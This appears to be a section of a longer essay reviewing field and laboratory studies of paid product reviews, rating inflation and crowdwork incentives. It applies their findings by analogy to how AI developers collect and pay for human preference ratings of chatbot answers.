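An experiment on eBay shows how ratings can shift even when a seller promises to pay for any honest answer. For *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, Cabral and Li (2012) sold USB memory sticks at an average price of $3.82. They offered some buyers $1 or $2 for feedback, whatever it said. They shipped some orders at once and held others for two weeks.

All the feedback on fast orders was positive, so a rebate could not improve it. The slow orders are more informative:

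| Rebate | Slow orders | Positive feedback | Neutral or negative feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| $1 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| $2 | 15 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

Among buyers who left feedback, the positive share rose from 58% without a rebate to 91% with a $2 rebate. Some unhappy buyers seem to have softened their feedback or kept quiet when offered the rebate. A quarter of buyers were unhappy, so if the rebate had only persuaded more contented buyers to write, about four of the 15 buyers offered $2 would still have complained, but only one did.

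The samples are very small. If the rebate had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 7 of 12 and 10 of 11 would still occur about 15% of the time, according to an exact test. Cabral and Li also ran the $1 and $2 offers on slow orders in different months. In the published version, *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* (2015), they interpret the results as buyers returning a favour.

In the laboratory, too, modest side payments from sellers to raters had large effects on whether ratings were favourable, even though the two had no chance to build a lasting relationship. Payments can therefore buy praise even when raters have no hope of being rehired, so a one-off contract does not guarantee honest ratings.

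Sellers on Taobao deposited money for rebates in advance but did not control which reviews earned them. Taobao used an algorithm to select reviews that were informative enough, based on their length, their content and whether they mentioned the product's main features, regardless of whether they were favourable. The average cash rebate was 1.41 yuan, or about 23 US cents.

Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2016), in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, analysed almost seven million transactions from 12,857 Taobao sellers, comparing the same seller's sales of the same product in months with and without a rebate. Rebates led to longer reviews, a very slightly lower share of positive ratings, and nearly 30% more sales. Li and colleagues attribute the increase in sales to shoppers treating the rebate as a sign of quality, since a seller who expects bad reviews has little reason to pay for honest ones.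 Consistent with this, sellers with better ratings were more likely to offer rebates.

Some Taobao sellers pressured buyers to change bad feedback by telephoning them repeatedly. Sellers also chose when to offer rebates, so other changes to a listing could have affected the results. Ratings did rise when Taobao sellers gave away whole products. *An Empirical Study of Free Product Sampling and Rating Bias* reports an increase of 1.1%, or about 0.05 stars for a product rated 4.5, and attributes it to gratitude.

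The main field studies line up as follows:

| Scheme | Who funded the reward | Who controlled it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free products on Amazon before the ban | Sellers | Sellers | 0.48 stars above verified reviews |
| eBay rebates | Seller | Seller | More positive feedback after slow shipping |
| Amazon Vine | Sellers | Amazon | No significant difference from verified reviews |
| Taobao rebates | Sellers | Taobao | Slightly smaller share of positive ratings |
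| Airbnb coupons | Airbnb | Airbnb | Mean fell from 4.48 to 4.41 stars |

Ratings rose when the seller controlled the reward but not when a platform did. Sterner similarly distinguishes rebates run by sellers from those run by a neutral party. This pattern suggests that who controls the reward matters, but the schemes also differed in their products, rewards and measures of success.

### Labs, vendors and raters

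None of these studies had people rate a chatbot's answers, so they apply to AI raters only by analogy. The analogy is closest when a lab pays for ratings of its own model and plans to publish them, because the lab wants praise, as a seller does. Conflicts can also arise when the ratings stay private. The lab as a whole gains from accurate training data, but a team whose model needs good scores to be released may prefer flattering ratings.

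A lab usually pays raters through a vendor, which wants the lab to renew its contract. The vendor can please the lab by keeping raters whose past ratings the lab liked, much as Amazon's sellers found favourable reviewers. Suppose that half of a vendor's 100 raters choose the lab's answers 60% of the time and the other half choose them 40% of the time. The lab's overall win rate is 50%. If the lab complains about the second group and the vendor drops half of that group, the win rate rises to 53.3%, even though every remaining rater still gives an honest opinion.

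Raters, in turn, want more work. An Amazon reviewer knew that the seller wanted five stars, but a rater comparing two unlabelled answers may not know which one the client wants to win, and often both come from the client's own models. The rater is more likely to guess which answer a supervisor would choose, or to give the kind of verdict supervisors seem to like. The hope of being rehired may produce conformity more often than praise. That would still harm the data, because the reward model would be trained on the supervisor's taste as if it were the judgement of many people.

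### Hiding which model wrote an answer

Raters can't deliberately favour the client's model if they don't know which answer it wrote. In its anonymous comparisons, Arena shows the models' names only after the visitor has voted. For contracted work, the lab should also hide the names from the vendor. Otherwise the vendor could work out which raters favour its client's model and give them more items.

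The review studies offer little direct support for this safeguard, because reviewers on Amazon, eBay and Taobao all knew what they were rating. Vine used a different protection, which was to hide the reviewers from the sellers. The equivalent for AI preference data is to stop the team that built a model from identifying or choosing the people who judge it. A developer can use both protections.

Raters may recognise a model even when its name is removed. Chatbots sometimes name themselves, and a rater who reads hundreds of answers may come to recognise one model's headings or favourite phrases. Developers can delete self-references and randomise which answer appears first. Removing all formatting would hide more, but raters would then judge answers in a form that users will not see. Developers can test whether the models are hidden by asking raters to guess which one wrote each answer. If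 the raters do clearly better than chance, at least some of them can still identify the models.

Hiding model names also does less to keep raters from favoring the client when they score one answer at a time. If they know the client and assume that every answer comes from its model, they can score all the answers generously.

The developer can easily test whether names sway paid raters by showing the names on a random half of the items and hiding them on the rest. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the client's win rate from 50% to 55% would require roughly 1,600 independent judgements in each half, and more if each rater judges many items. Arena's anonymous voting shows that hiding names is practical, but only this kind of comparison would show how much bias it prevents.

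### Separating the judges from the judged

The evidence from Vine and Taobao suggests that a lab collecting its own ratings should split the work between two teams. The team that built the model can pay for the ratings, but another team should recruit the raters, write their instructions, assess their work and decide who stays. The builders should not see individual raters' results until those decisions are final. This is an inference by analogy, since the review studies did not test the arrangement inside a company.

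It also has a limit, which an experiment by Lafky and Wilson (2018), in *Quantity Versus Quality*, helps to explain. Participants drew a number from one of two urns, which stood for products, and could send a rating from one to five to another participant. The recipient could pay to see the rating, then chose either urn or a safe alternative of known value. Lafky and Wilson compared a version without rewards with three ways of paying the person who sent the rating:

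- In the first, recipients paid whenever they looked at a rating. More information reached them, but the fees left them worse off than they were without rewards.
- In the second, a marketplace paid if the recipient saw the rating and then bought either product. Participants sent many more ratings, with a modest loss of accuracy, and Lafky and Wilson judge this the best balance.
- In the third, the producer paid if the recipient chose the product that the sender had tried. This gave the worst information of the three.

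A sender paid by the marketplace had no reason to lie about which product was better, but did have a reason to discourage the safe alternative. Similarly, a lab's central rating team can compare two versions of the lab's own model without caring which wins, but it may care a great deal when one of the models is a rival's. Keeping the rating team separate within the lab is therefore better suited to producing training data than to supporting published claims about competitors.

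For published claims, an independent evaluator is the more natural choice. But an evaluator that depends on labs for its income has an incentive to please them, just as a vendor does. A fixed fee paid in advance would weaken that incentive, as would funding from several competing labs. The evaluator should also choose its own raters and be free to publish whatever it finds.

The right to publish matters because a lab can mislead people with honest ratings. Suppose a model is level with its rival and the lab commissions ten evaluations of 500 comparisons each. By chance alone, the best of the ten will show a win rate of about 53.4% on average. If the lab publishes only that one, readers will see a small lead that isn't real, even though no rater, vendor or evaluator falsified anything.

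## Choosing between scores and comparisons

Even a rating team with no stake in the result has to choose between asking for scores and asking for comparisons. Lenient raters can make scores nearly useless without affecting comparisons, provided each rater is equally generous to both answers.

### When leniency cancels out

The table shows three ways in which a lenient rater might score a pair of answers.

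| Type of leniency | Deserved scores | Reported scores | Deserved gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point for every answer | 3.5 and 4.0 | 4.0 and 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half a point, but the scale stops at 5 | 4.2 and 4.8 | 4.7 and 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| More for the worse answer | 3.0 and 4.0 | 3.8 and 4.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, both answers look better than they are, but the second still leads by half a point. In the second row, the better answer would rise to 5.3, but the scale stops at 5.0. It loses half of its lead, and no later correction can recover it, because an answer that deserved 4.5 would also have received 5.0. In the third row, the worse answer is inflated by 0.8 and the better one by 0.3, so the gap halves even without a ceiling. Paid reviews on Amazon roughly followed this third pattern, with worse products inflated more.

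A rater who compares answers directly avoids the first two problems, because there is no score to inflate and no maximum to reach. A developer who collects scores and later converts them into pairs can still lose information at the top of the scale. Lambert describes one such method, which pairs the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Two answers that both received 5.0 would not form a usable pair, however much they differed.

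Direct comparison may not solve the third problem. It helps if the rater only dislikes writing down a low number, but a rater who forgives a weak answer's faults while reading it will probably forgive them in a comparison too. If one point on the scale corresponds to one unit of reward in the Bradley–Terry model, halving the gap between two answers from 1.0 to 0.5 would lower the share of raters who choose the better one from 73% to 62%.

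A rater's leniency cancels out only if the same person judges both answers. If a lenient rater gives 4.3 to an answer worth 3.8, and another rater gives 4.0 to an answer worth 4.0, the worse answer gets the higher score. Comparisons also don't remove leniency towards one side, such as the client's model.

### Why scores rise

Some of the best evidence on leniency comes from a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for remote jobs such as programming and data entry. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) found that the average rating there rose from 3.96 stars at the start of 2006 to 4.86 at the start of 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% over the period they studied.

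To test whether ratings rose because freelancers had improved, Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the written comments. By the start of 2016, the model predicted an average of only 4.25 stars from the comments, so lower standards accounted for 0.61 of the 0.90-star rise, or about 68%. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Employers may also have started writing kinder comments, in which case 68% is too low.

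The marketplace also asked employers privately whether they would hire the same person again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public during the same period. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Hardly anyone praised a freelancer in private and criticised them in public. The marketplace later replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over nine months, these scores fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly.

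Filippas and colleagues explain the difference by the harm that a bad public rating does to a freelancer. Employers bear some of that harm themselves, because the freelancer may complain or because they feel guilty. In the researchers' model, employer $i$ hides a bad experience when

$$b \le c_i\,\Delta w$$

Here $b$ is the value the employer places on honesty, $\Delta w$ is the pay the freelancer would lose through a bad rating, and $c_i$ is the fraction of that loss the employer feels. If a bad rating would cost the freelancer $100 and the employer feels a tenth of that, the employer will be honest only if honesty is worth more than $10 to them. Once most freelancers have five stars, a four-star rating also does real damage, so employers become reluctant to give one.

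In March 2015, the marketplace began to show each freelancer's average private score on their profile, which let the researchers test this explanation. It updated the average only after five new scores so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. Employers who feared only retaliation would have had little reason to change their scores. But private scores rose by an average of 0.13 points relative to what the written comments predicted, and the gap widened month by month. The effect was small, but it suggests that employers were reluctant to hurt freelancers even anonymously. Alternatively, Filippas and colleagues note, freelancers may have begun to press for high private scores once those scores mattered.

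Fear of retaliation had only a modest effect on average ratings at Airbnb, where guests and hosts review each other. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, analysed an experiment from May and June 2014. In the control group, Airbnb published each review immediately, so the second person could return praise or take revenge. In the treatment group, it hid both reviews until both people had written or the deadline had passed. Hiding the reviews lowered the share of guests' ratings with five stars from 74% to 73% and raised the share of their reviews with negative text from 13% to 14%.

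Although these averages changed little, Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings when reviews were hidden, because they were less able to retaliate. Hiding reviews therefore reduced undeserved harshness as well as undeserved praise, and the average guest rating fell by just 0.25%. It also led more people to write reviews, partly because they were curious about what the other person had said, so some of the change may be due to who reviewed. Hiding reviews doesn't prevent rating inflation in the long run, since the labour market's ratings climbed even though it already hid feedback in this way.

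Filippas and colleagues expect little rating inflation when people rate products such as films, because reviewers face no consequences for a bad rating. The same reasoning applies to raters who score model answers, since a chatbot can't retaliate or lose wages. It does not apply when a senior rater scores a colleague's work and a low score could get the colleague fired. A developer should therefore be more suspicious of a vendor's internal scores for its raters than of the raters' scores for answers.

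### Better wording for scores

Raters may also give top marks because the scale doesn't define what a top mark means. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, Garg and Johari (2018) added a question to the feedback form of an online labour market and randomly assigned employers to one of six versions. Employers gave the highest rating in 80.6% of answers on a plain numerical scale, but in at most 35.8% on versions that described the levels in words, such as by comparing the freelancer with others the employer had hired.

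A scale can't separate the good from the excellent when four in five people get the top mark, so the verbal versions at least leave room for differences. But Filippas and colleagues warn that changes such as a higher top mark may only postpone inflation, since employers will still want to avoid harming freelancers. Raters who score chatbots have less reason to worry about harming anyone, so the benefit of clear wording might last longer with them. A developer could define 5 as "I could not improve this answer" instead of "excellent", and show raters an example of each level.

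Some employers limit the share of high marks a rater can give. Filippas and colleagues mention that senior officers in the US Army may rate no more than half of the officers they assess as "most qualified". The limit makes the rating partly a comparison, because each top mark leaves one fewer for the other officers. Such a limit would be awkward to apply to raters who see one answer at a time, since a run of easy questions might produce ten excellent answers in a row. Filippas and colleagues see the same difficulty in markets where buyers rate sellers one by one.

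### What comparisons leave out

A comparison doesn't show whether either answer was good. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so it treats a 2 against a 1 the same as a 5 against a 4. If every answer to a question about drug doses is dangerous, training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to give the least dangerous one, and the developer can't tell from the data that they were all dangerous.

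A simple remedy is to add more options. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, had raters listen to two anonymous samples and choose A, B, "both good" or "both bad". Raters then compared the samples on six specific qualities and could not go back to change their overall choice. The researchers wanted an immediate judgement that raters had not adjusted to fit their later reasons. The same options would work for written answers, but "both good" and "both bad" are absolute judgements, so they bring back some leniency, because a generous rater will call a mediocre pair good.

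Comparisons also cause trouble when two answers are about equally good. Suppose that raters judge 1,000 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, and that 300 of the pairs are too close to call. The longer answer wins half of the other 700. If raters have to choose and pick the longer answer in 80% of the close pairs, it wins 590 times in total. A reward model that used only length would learn to score longer answers about 0.36 higher, although length had nothing to do with quality in any of the pairs. If raters could mark the close pairs as ties, the longer answer would win half of the remaining decisions.

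A coarse scale for single items reduces the effect of slight bias, as a change on a gig-work platform illustrates. According to JBHE's *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work*, a news summary of the research, non-White workers averaged 4.72 stars and White workers 4.79, and this small difference led non-White workers to earn 91 cents for every dollar White workers earned. The earnings gap disappeared when the platform replaced stars with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* explains that five stars let customers express a slight bias by withholding the last star from someone who had done well. With only two options, that worker still gets a thumbs-up. But when raters must choose between two nearly equal answers, a slight bias can decide the winner.

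Comparisons are no cure for shortcuts either.

### Grades, ties and rubrics

Developers can ask raters which answer is better and by how much. Lambert describes five-level scales, which include a tie in the middle, and eight-level scales, which, like NVIDIA's, don't allow ties. Grades separate a narrow win from a clear one, but they also depend on how each rater uses the scale, since one person's "slightly better" may be another's "much better".

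Strength of preference may matter less for ranking models. In *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, raters scored each of two answers from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect) and could label common faults. They then compared the answers on a five-level scale with a tie in the middle. Cohere found that accounting for strength of preference did not change the ranking of the models, although the finer scale made raters more confident in their choices. A typical evaluation used 800 samples and about 65 raters.

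Cohere's raters scored before they compared, while the speech raters gave their overall choice first. The order could affect the results. Someone who has given A a 4 and B a 3 will be reluctant to prefer B, and someone who has given both a 5 may feel obliged to call a tie. If many scores are at the top of the scale, scoring first could therefore produce ties that hide real preferences. Neither study tested this, so asking for the comparison first is safer.

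Developers who allow ties must also decide how to count them. Cohere counts each one as half a win:

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\times\text{ties}}{\text{wins}+\text{ties}+\text{losses}}$$

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) instead discards ties, on the grounds that including them can only reduce how much each judgement reveals about which model is better. This is reasonable for detecting a difference but can mislead readers about its size. If 120 raters prefer the new model, 80 prefer the old one and 800 see no difference, the new model wins 60% of the decisive judgements, but its win rate by Cohere's formula is 52%. The developer also has to pay for 1,000 judgements to get 200 that count. Publishing all three totals lets readers calculate either figure.

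*Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), which deals with search results, cites several earlier studies in which people agreed with one another more when they compared documents than when they gave each one a score. The same may be true of chatbot answers, but raters can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all favour the longer answer whether or not it is better.

A rubric divides a single score into smaller questions, such as whether the answer gives the maximum dose and whether it tells the user when to see a doctor. Yes-or-no questions leave less room for generosity than a mark out of five. Garg and Johari's experiment gives some indirect support for such specific wording, although it tested labels for rating freelancers, not checklists for answers. Rubrics can have ceilings too, since a good answer and an excellent one will both meet every criterion if the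 criteria are easy. Raters using a rubric also can't give credit for a quality its author forgot, such as tact, which they might notice when comparing two whole answers.

### Formats for training and for evaluation

Direct comparisons are usually better than scores for training. The same rater should see both answers, so that uniform leniency does no harm. Raters should be able to declare a tie, because forced choices on close pairs can teach the model irrelevant preferences. They should also be able to mark both answers as bad, so that the developer can ask an expert to write a better one for the chatbot to learn from. Scores are worth collecting if they take little extra time, but the developer should check that they mean the same thing to different raters.

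In an evaluation, a developer can use comparisons to show that a new model is better than an old one, and report the ties. To show that a model is good enough to release, the developer needs single scores or a rubric, because a model can beat a poor predecessor and still be unsafe. A rubric with specific criteria is probably better for medical or legal answers, where a developer can list the serious errors in advance. Single scores with clearly described levels suit tone and helpfulness, which are harder to reduce to a checklist.

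Raters' standards can change, so scores from different months need a common reference. The developer can provide one by mixing unlabelled answers from the earlier round into the new batch. Suppose the old model averaged 3.9 in March and the new one averages 4.5 in September. If September's raters give the old answers an average of 4.2, the new model's real lead is about 0.3 points, and the other 0.3 points of the increase come from more generous scoring.

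## Choosing what the pay depends on

After choosing a format, a developer has to decide what raters earn money for. It can pay a flat sum for a whole job, a rate for each item, an hourly wage, or a bonus for good work on top of any of these. The choice matters because careful work takes longer. NVIDIA's raters judged comparisons of about a thousand words, which take roughly four minutes to read. At 50 cents per comparison, a rater who reads every word earns $7.50 an hour, while one who skims each pair in a minute earns $30. An hourly wage removes the reason to skim, but it also gives raters no reason to work quickly when they could.

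A customer who gets a coupon for a review is also paid per item, usually regardless of the review's quality. Experiments on reviews are therefore most useful for showing what people do when their pay depends only on finishing. Experiments on paid online work are better for measuring accuracy, because the researchers often know the right answers.

### Rewards and the tone of reviews

People seem to write more positively when they expect a reward. Woolley and Sharif (2021) tested this in seven experiments, reported in *Incentives Increase Relative Positivity of Review Content and Enjoyment of Review Writing*. Participants reviewed products and services such as video streaming, a recent fast-food meal and a breakfast cereal. Cash payments were only 20 cents or $1. According to *Let's Talk About Incentivizing Reviews*, a marketing guide, one experiment divided 800 streaming users into four groups,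 offered 20 cents, entry in a lottery for $200, entry in a lottery for AirPods of the same value, or nothing. Woolley and Sharif then used language-processing software and human judges to measure the balance of positive and negative emotion in the text.

In one of the later experiments, Cornell students reviewed their dining halls. All of them were paid, but only half knew they would be before they wrote. Fleischman (2021), in *Incentivized product reviews*, reports that payment raised positivity by 55%. This figure describes the mix of emotion in the text, so it can't be converted into star ratings.

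El-Shamandi Ahmed and Jeon (2022), in *Why It's Wise to Pay Customers to Write Reviews*, interviewed Woolley and Sharif about the results. Woolley and Sharif think the pleasure of getting a reward makes reviewers enjoy writing more, and that their good mood affects what they write. This can happen even if reviewers don't feel they owe the company anything.

The effect was smaller when the reward was less closely tied to writing, for example when participants received it for taking part in the experiment. In the breakfast cereal experiment, payment also did not produce positive reviews from participants who had first read negative information about the manufacturer. The explanation implies that $5 would make reviews more positive than 5 cents would, but Woolley and Sharif did not systematically vary the amount.

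These results seem to conflict with the MTurk experiment on employer ratings, in which small cash rewards did not noticeably change the scores of people required to leave a rating. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured, since someone can describe a three-star meal more cheerfully and still give it three stars. The employer experiment was also too small to rule out a modest rise in scores.

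A good mood would probably raise a rater's scores for all answers, so it should distort single scores more than comparisons. If Woolley and Sharif are right about the link between reward and task, it should also matter how closely pay follows each judgement. Yupp linked the two closely by showing users their credits on a virtual scratch card after a round of feedback. An hourly wage paid at the end of the month is less closely linked to each judgement, so it might inflate scores less. Nobody in these experiments rated a chatbot, so a developer would need to test this.

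### More reviews, but not more care

*Stimulating Online Reviews by Combining Financial Incentives and Social Norms* (Burtch, Hong and colleagues, 2018) compared paying customers for reviews with a free alternative, telling them how many other buyers had written one. The experiment randomly assigned 2,000 recent customers of a Chinese children's clothing retailer to five groups of about 400. One group received no message, and a second received a text message asking for a review. The other three received the request along with an offer of a coupon worth 10 yuan (about $1.50), a statement that 3,786 other buyers had written reviews in the previous month, or both.

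| Message | Reviews written | Length compared with a plain request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | No clear difference |
| Plain request | 27 | n/a |
| Coupon | 73 | No clear difference |
| Number of other reviewers | 41 | Nearly 50% longer |
| Both | 70 | Nearly 50% longer |

The coupon brought in far more reviews, but it did not make them longer. Telling customers how many others had written reviews made reviews longer but did less to increase their number. The two together produced the most text overall. A 5-yuan coupon did about as well as the 10-yuan one. Reviews written after a plain request averaged only about ten words, so "50% longer" means about five more words. Two assistants who didn't know which message each customer had received judged the longer reviews more helpful.

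Burtch and colleagues wanted to know whether money changes people's effort or merely attracts people who make little effort. In a second experiment, they invited 1,193 MTurk workers to comment on a survey they had completed a day and a half earlier. Offering 4 cents raised the number who commented from 66 to 95, in groups of about 200. Some invitations mentioned both the payment and the number of previous commenters. Workers who accepted these invitations then saw a reminder of one or the other, which could affect only their effort because they had already agreed to comment. Those reminded of the money wrote somewhat less than those reminded of the other commenters, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

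Burtch and colleagues got a clearer answer from a much larger set of Amazon reviews, 90,764 written by 57,469 people. After adjusting for the product, the reviewer and the month, they found that reviews written in return for a discount were about 6% shorter and 0.031 stars higher. The effect on stars is much smaller than the 0.48-star gap between seller-paid and verified reviews of the same products, probably in part because they compared paid and unpaid reviews by the same person. But the average person wrote fewer than two reviews, so the estimate depends on the minority who wrote both kinds. In their two experiments, they found no difference in sentiment.

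Paying for reviews can also lower their average quality without making anyone less careful. *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform* (Khern-am-nuai and colleagues, 2018) studied a review platform that suddenly started to pay, using Amazon as a comparison. Burtch and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the work, say the platform was the retailer Best Buy and the reward was 50 cents in loyalty points. After the change, reviews became more positive and their quality fell. Existing reviewers wrote fewer reviews, but the quality of those reviews did not drop, so the overall decline in quality seems to have come from new reviewers attracted by the reward.

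The new reviews also went disproportionately to products that already had high ratings, which may explain some of the extra positivity. Raters who can choose their own items can be selective in a similar way. If every comparison pays 50 cents, they will prefer short, easy pairs, and the hard ones will stay in the queue or go to the least picky raters. A vendor can avoid this by assigning items or by paying more for long pairs.

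### What happens to unpaid ratings

Many developers collect unpaid votes from users as well as paid ones from raters, or might pay users for a while and then stop. Research on reviews suggests that paying for some contributions can affect unpaid ones.

A study by Dandan Qiao and collaborators, described by NUS Computing at the National University of Singapore, covered more than a million people who reviewed products on Amazon between 2011 and 2014. The researchers used machine learning to identify people who had received rewards for reviews, then tracked their unpaid reviews. These reviewers went on to write fewer unpaid reviews, which were also shorter, more positive and plainer in their language. The change was larger among people who had written more paid reviews. It was smaller for products such as electronics, which can be described by their features, than for video games or beauty products,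 where taste matters more.

Qiao thinks payment makes people feel controlled and so weakens their wish to help. But nobody assigned the rewards at random, and the reviewers who accepted them may have been losing interest anyway. Their reviews may also have become more positive because they were choosing better products. Members of Amazon's Vine programme rated their own purchases higher after receiving free samples, apparently for that reason. Better choices would not so easily explain why the reviews got shorter.

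A laboratory experiment gives more direct evidence that payment can displace goodwill. In van Straaten's *Incentive Schemes in Customer Rating Systems*, participants repeatedly bought one of seven imaginary products and then decided whether to rate it. Ratings helped other participants choose. A rebate for rating produced the most ratings but weakened altruism as a reason to give them. A gift that participants could keep whether or not they rated produced a smaller increase without displacing altruistic ratings. Van Straaten also cites a field study by Sun and colleagues in which a monetary reward increased reviews from poorly connected members of an online community by 1,400% and cut reviews from well-connected members by 90%.

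If chatbot users behave similarly, a developer that introduces payments could lose its most public-spirited voters and keep the ones who need the money. A short trial of payments would be especially risky, because the volunteers might not return when the payments stop. *Mitigating the Adverse Effect of Monetary Incentives on Voluntary Contributions Online* (Qiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving people goals or challenges along with the payment. NUS Computing reports that this helped produce good reviews in experiments on MTurk.

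Paying some reviewers might even affect those who review for free. Park, Aziz and Lee, in *Do Incentivized Reviews Poison the Well?*, studied unpaid reviews on Amazon after the site banned most paid ones in October 2016. In a 2022 version, they compared 2,750 products that had relied on paid reviews with 18,879 that had not. After the ban, the first group received more unpaid reviews, and readers found them more helpful, but the reviews were more negative and shorter, with fewer images. In a 2024 version, they used a different statistical method and again found more reviews and more helpful ones, but this time the reviews became more positive and longer, with more images.

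Only the results for number and helpfulness held when the method changed, so the others are too unstable to rely on. The setting also differs from most preference voting. Amazon's customers could read the paid reviews and their disclaimers, and may have copied them or lost trust in the site. Visitors to Arena vote without seeing how anyone else voted on the pair. If a developer mixes paid and unpaid votes, the more realistic danger is that volunteers learn that others are paid for the same work. Marking every vote as paid or unpaid would at least let the developer see whether volunteers start to leave.

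### Does higher pay improve accuracy?

Tone and length are only rough signs of care, and paid online work offers a better measure. In two experiments on MTurk, Mason and Watts found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. They attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount by the first figure one sees. Workers paid more also thought the work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than workers paid less.

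Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result. They asked 1,000 MTurk workers to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone earned 50 cents. After accepting the job, some randomly chosen workers learned that they would receive another dollar whatever they did. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average.

Ho and colleagues suspected that the workers were worried about rejection. On MTurk, a client can refuse to pay for work it considers poor, and a refusal also damages the worker's approval rating. Suppose that a worker expects to receive the payment $p$ with probability $\pi_c$ after careful work and $\pi_h$ after hasty work, and that taking care costs effort worth $c$. Careful work is then worthwhile if

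$$p\,(\pi_c-\pi_h)>c$$

If careful work raises the chance of payment from 85% to 95%, it adds an average of 5 cents to a worker's pay on a 50-cent job and 15 cents on a $1.50 job. A worker who wants at least 10 cents for the extra effort will take care only on the $1.50 job. If the client guarantees payment, careful work adds nothing to the worker's pay because the chance of payment is the same either way.

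To test this, the researchers guaranteed some workers the basic 50 cents if they found at least one mistake. Among workers offered no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Fear of rejection seems to have made people more careful. It may also explain why other studies found no benefit from higher pay, since those studies used easy tasks or gave instructions that made clear what the client would accept.

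The explanation doesn't account for all of the results. The guarantee lowered the score by 1.3 among workers with the extra dollar, but the dollar still seems to have raised the score by about 1.5 among workers who had little to fear. Perhaps they were grateful for good pay. In a later experiment, Ho and colleagues asked people to find differences between pairs of images, and compared $1.50 announced in advance with 50 cents plus a surprise dollar. Both groups did equally well, and better than workers paid only 50 cents, so surprise wasn't the cause, but gratitude could have been.

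### When a bonus for accuracy helps

In the proofreading experiment, another group could earn a $1 bonus by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. This group also found 1.3 more mistakes than workers without a bonus, but was paid 97 cents on average, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar. In the image task, workers who could earn $1 by getting 80% of the pairs right outperformed every other group, including the one that received $1.50 regardless of performance.

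Ho and colleagues then varied the target workers had to reach to earn the bonus. Workers did about equally well with targets of 25% and 75% of the mistakes others had found, but a target of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some gave up. Workers whose target was "five mistakes" found 1.9 fewer than workers whose target was 25% of what others had found, although a quarter of the 20 mistakes is also five. Those with the percentage target didn't know how many mistakes there were, and may have kept looking to be safe. If a developer tells raters the minimum amount of work that earns a bonus, they may do only that much.

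The size of the bonus mattered too. A bonus of 5 cents on top of 50 cents had no visible effect, while each extra dollar led workers to find about 1.4 more mistakes. Small bonuses probably explain why Shaw, Horton and Chen saw little variation in quality when they compared fourteen incentive schemes for inexpert raters. According to Ho and colleagues, the bonuses in that study were only 3 cents on a base of 30 cents. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin and colleagues, 2013) found that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort, but its smallest bonus was already four times the basic pay, and every group was offered one. It did find that changing the bonus from one task to the next affected both, so a developer that adjusts bonuses halfway through a project could create a difference between its early and late data.

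Even a large bonus can't help if trying harder doesn't produce a better answer. Ho and colleagues compared four tasks, using the time that workers spent as a sign of effort:

| Task | Gain with each extra minute | Effect of a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 0.42 more mistakes found | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Comparing images | 0.17 more correct answers | More correct answers |
| Copying out handwriting | None detected | None detected overall |
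| Transcribing speech with heavy accents | None detected | None detected |

Without a bonus, workers transcribed 95.2% of the handwriting correctly, so they had little room to improve. They transcribed only 75.4% of the speech correctly, but that was apparently the best they could do.

Comparing two chatbot answers can resemble any of these tasks. A rater checking a drug dose will do better with more time, much like a proofreader. Someone choosing between two short poems may know after one reading which they prefer. Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether people who take longer do better. A developer could run a separate pilot for each kind of question and compare the raters' choices with expert judgements. The result would only be a rough guide, since slower raters may also be more conscientious or may have left the page open.

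A more serious difficulty is that preference questions often have no right answer, so the developer has to base pay on a substitute for accuracy, and the obvious one is agreement with other raters. Shaw, Horton and Chen tested four schemes that made pay depend on performance. Of these, only the one that penalised workers for disagreeing with others clearly changed the results. Under such a penalty, a rater who sincerely prefers the unpopular answer loses money by saying so. The data may become more consistent but lose the minority's real opinions. Payment rules such as peer prediction are designed to avoid this.

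Readers' votes can also serve as a proxy for quality, and bonuses based on them may work for reviews. *When Paying Off for Reviews Pays Off*, by Yu, Khern-am-nuai and Pinsonneault, studied rewards that depended on review quality. According to Park, Aziz and Lee's summary, people who received these rewards went on to write more reviews, which were also longer and more helpful.

People's ratings of each other's work become unreliable when they are competing for the same money. In a laboratory experiment with 90 participants, groups of five wrote product reviews and rated how helpful the others' reviews were. In some groups everyone got €1 a round, and in others whoever wrote the highest-rated review got €5. The prize led people to mark down their rivals, so the average helpfulness score was 2.02 out of 5, compared with 2.91 in the groups with equal pay. But the prize also improved the reviews.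 Outsiders who judged a sample gave the prize groups higher marks, 3.56 against 3.17. A vendor that gives a monthly prize to the best rater should therefore keep the contestants from scoring one another.

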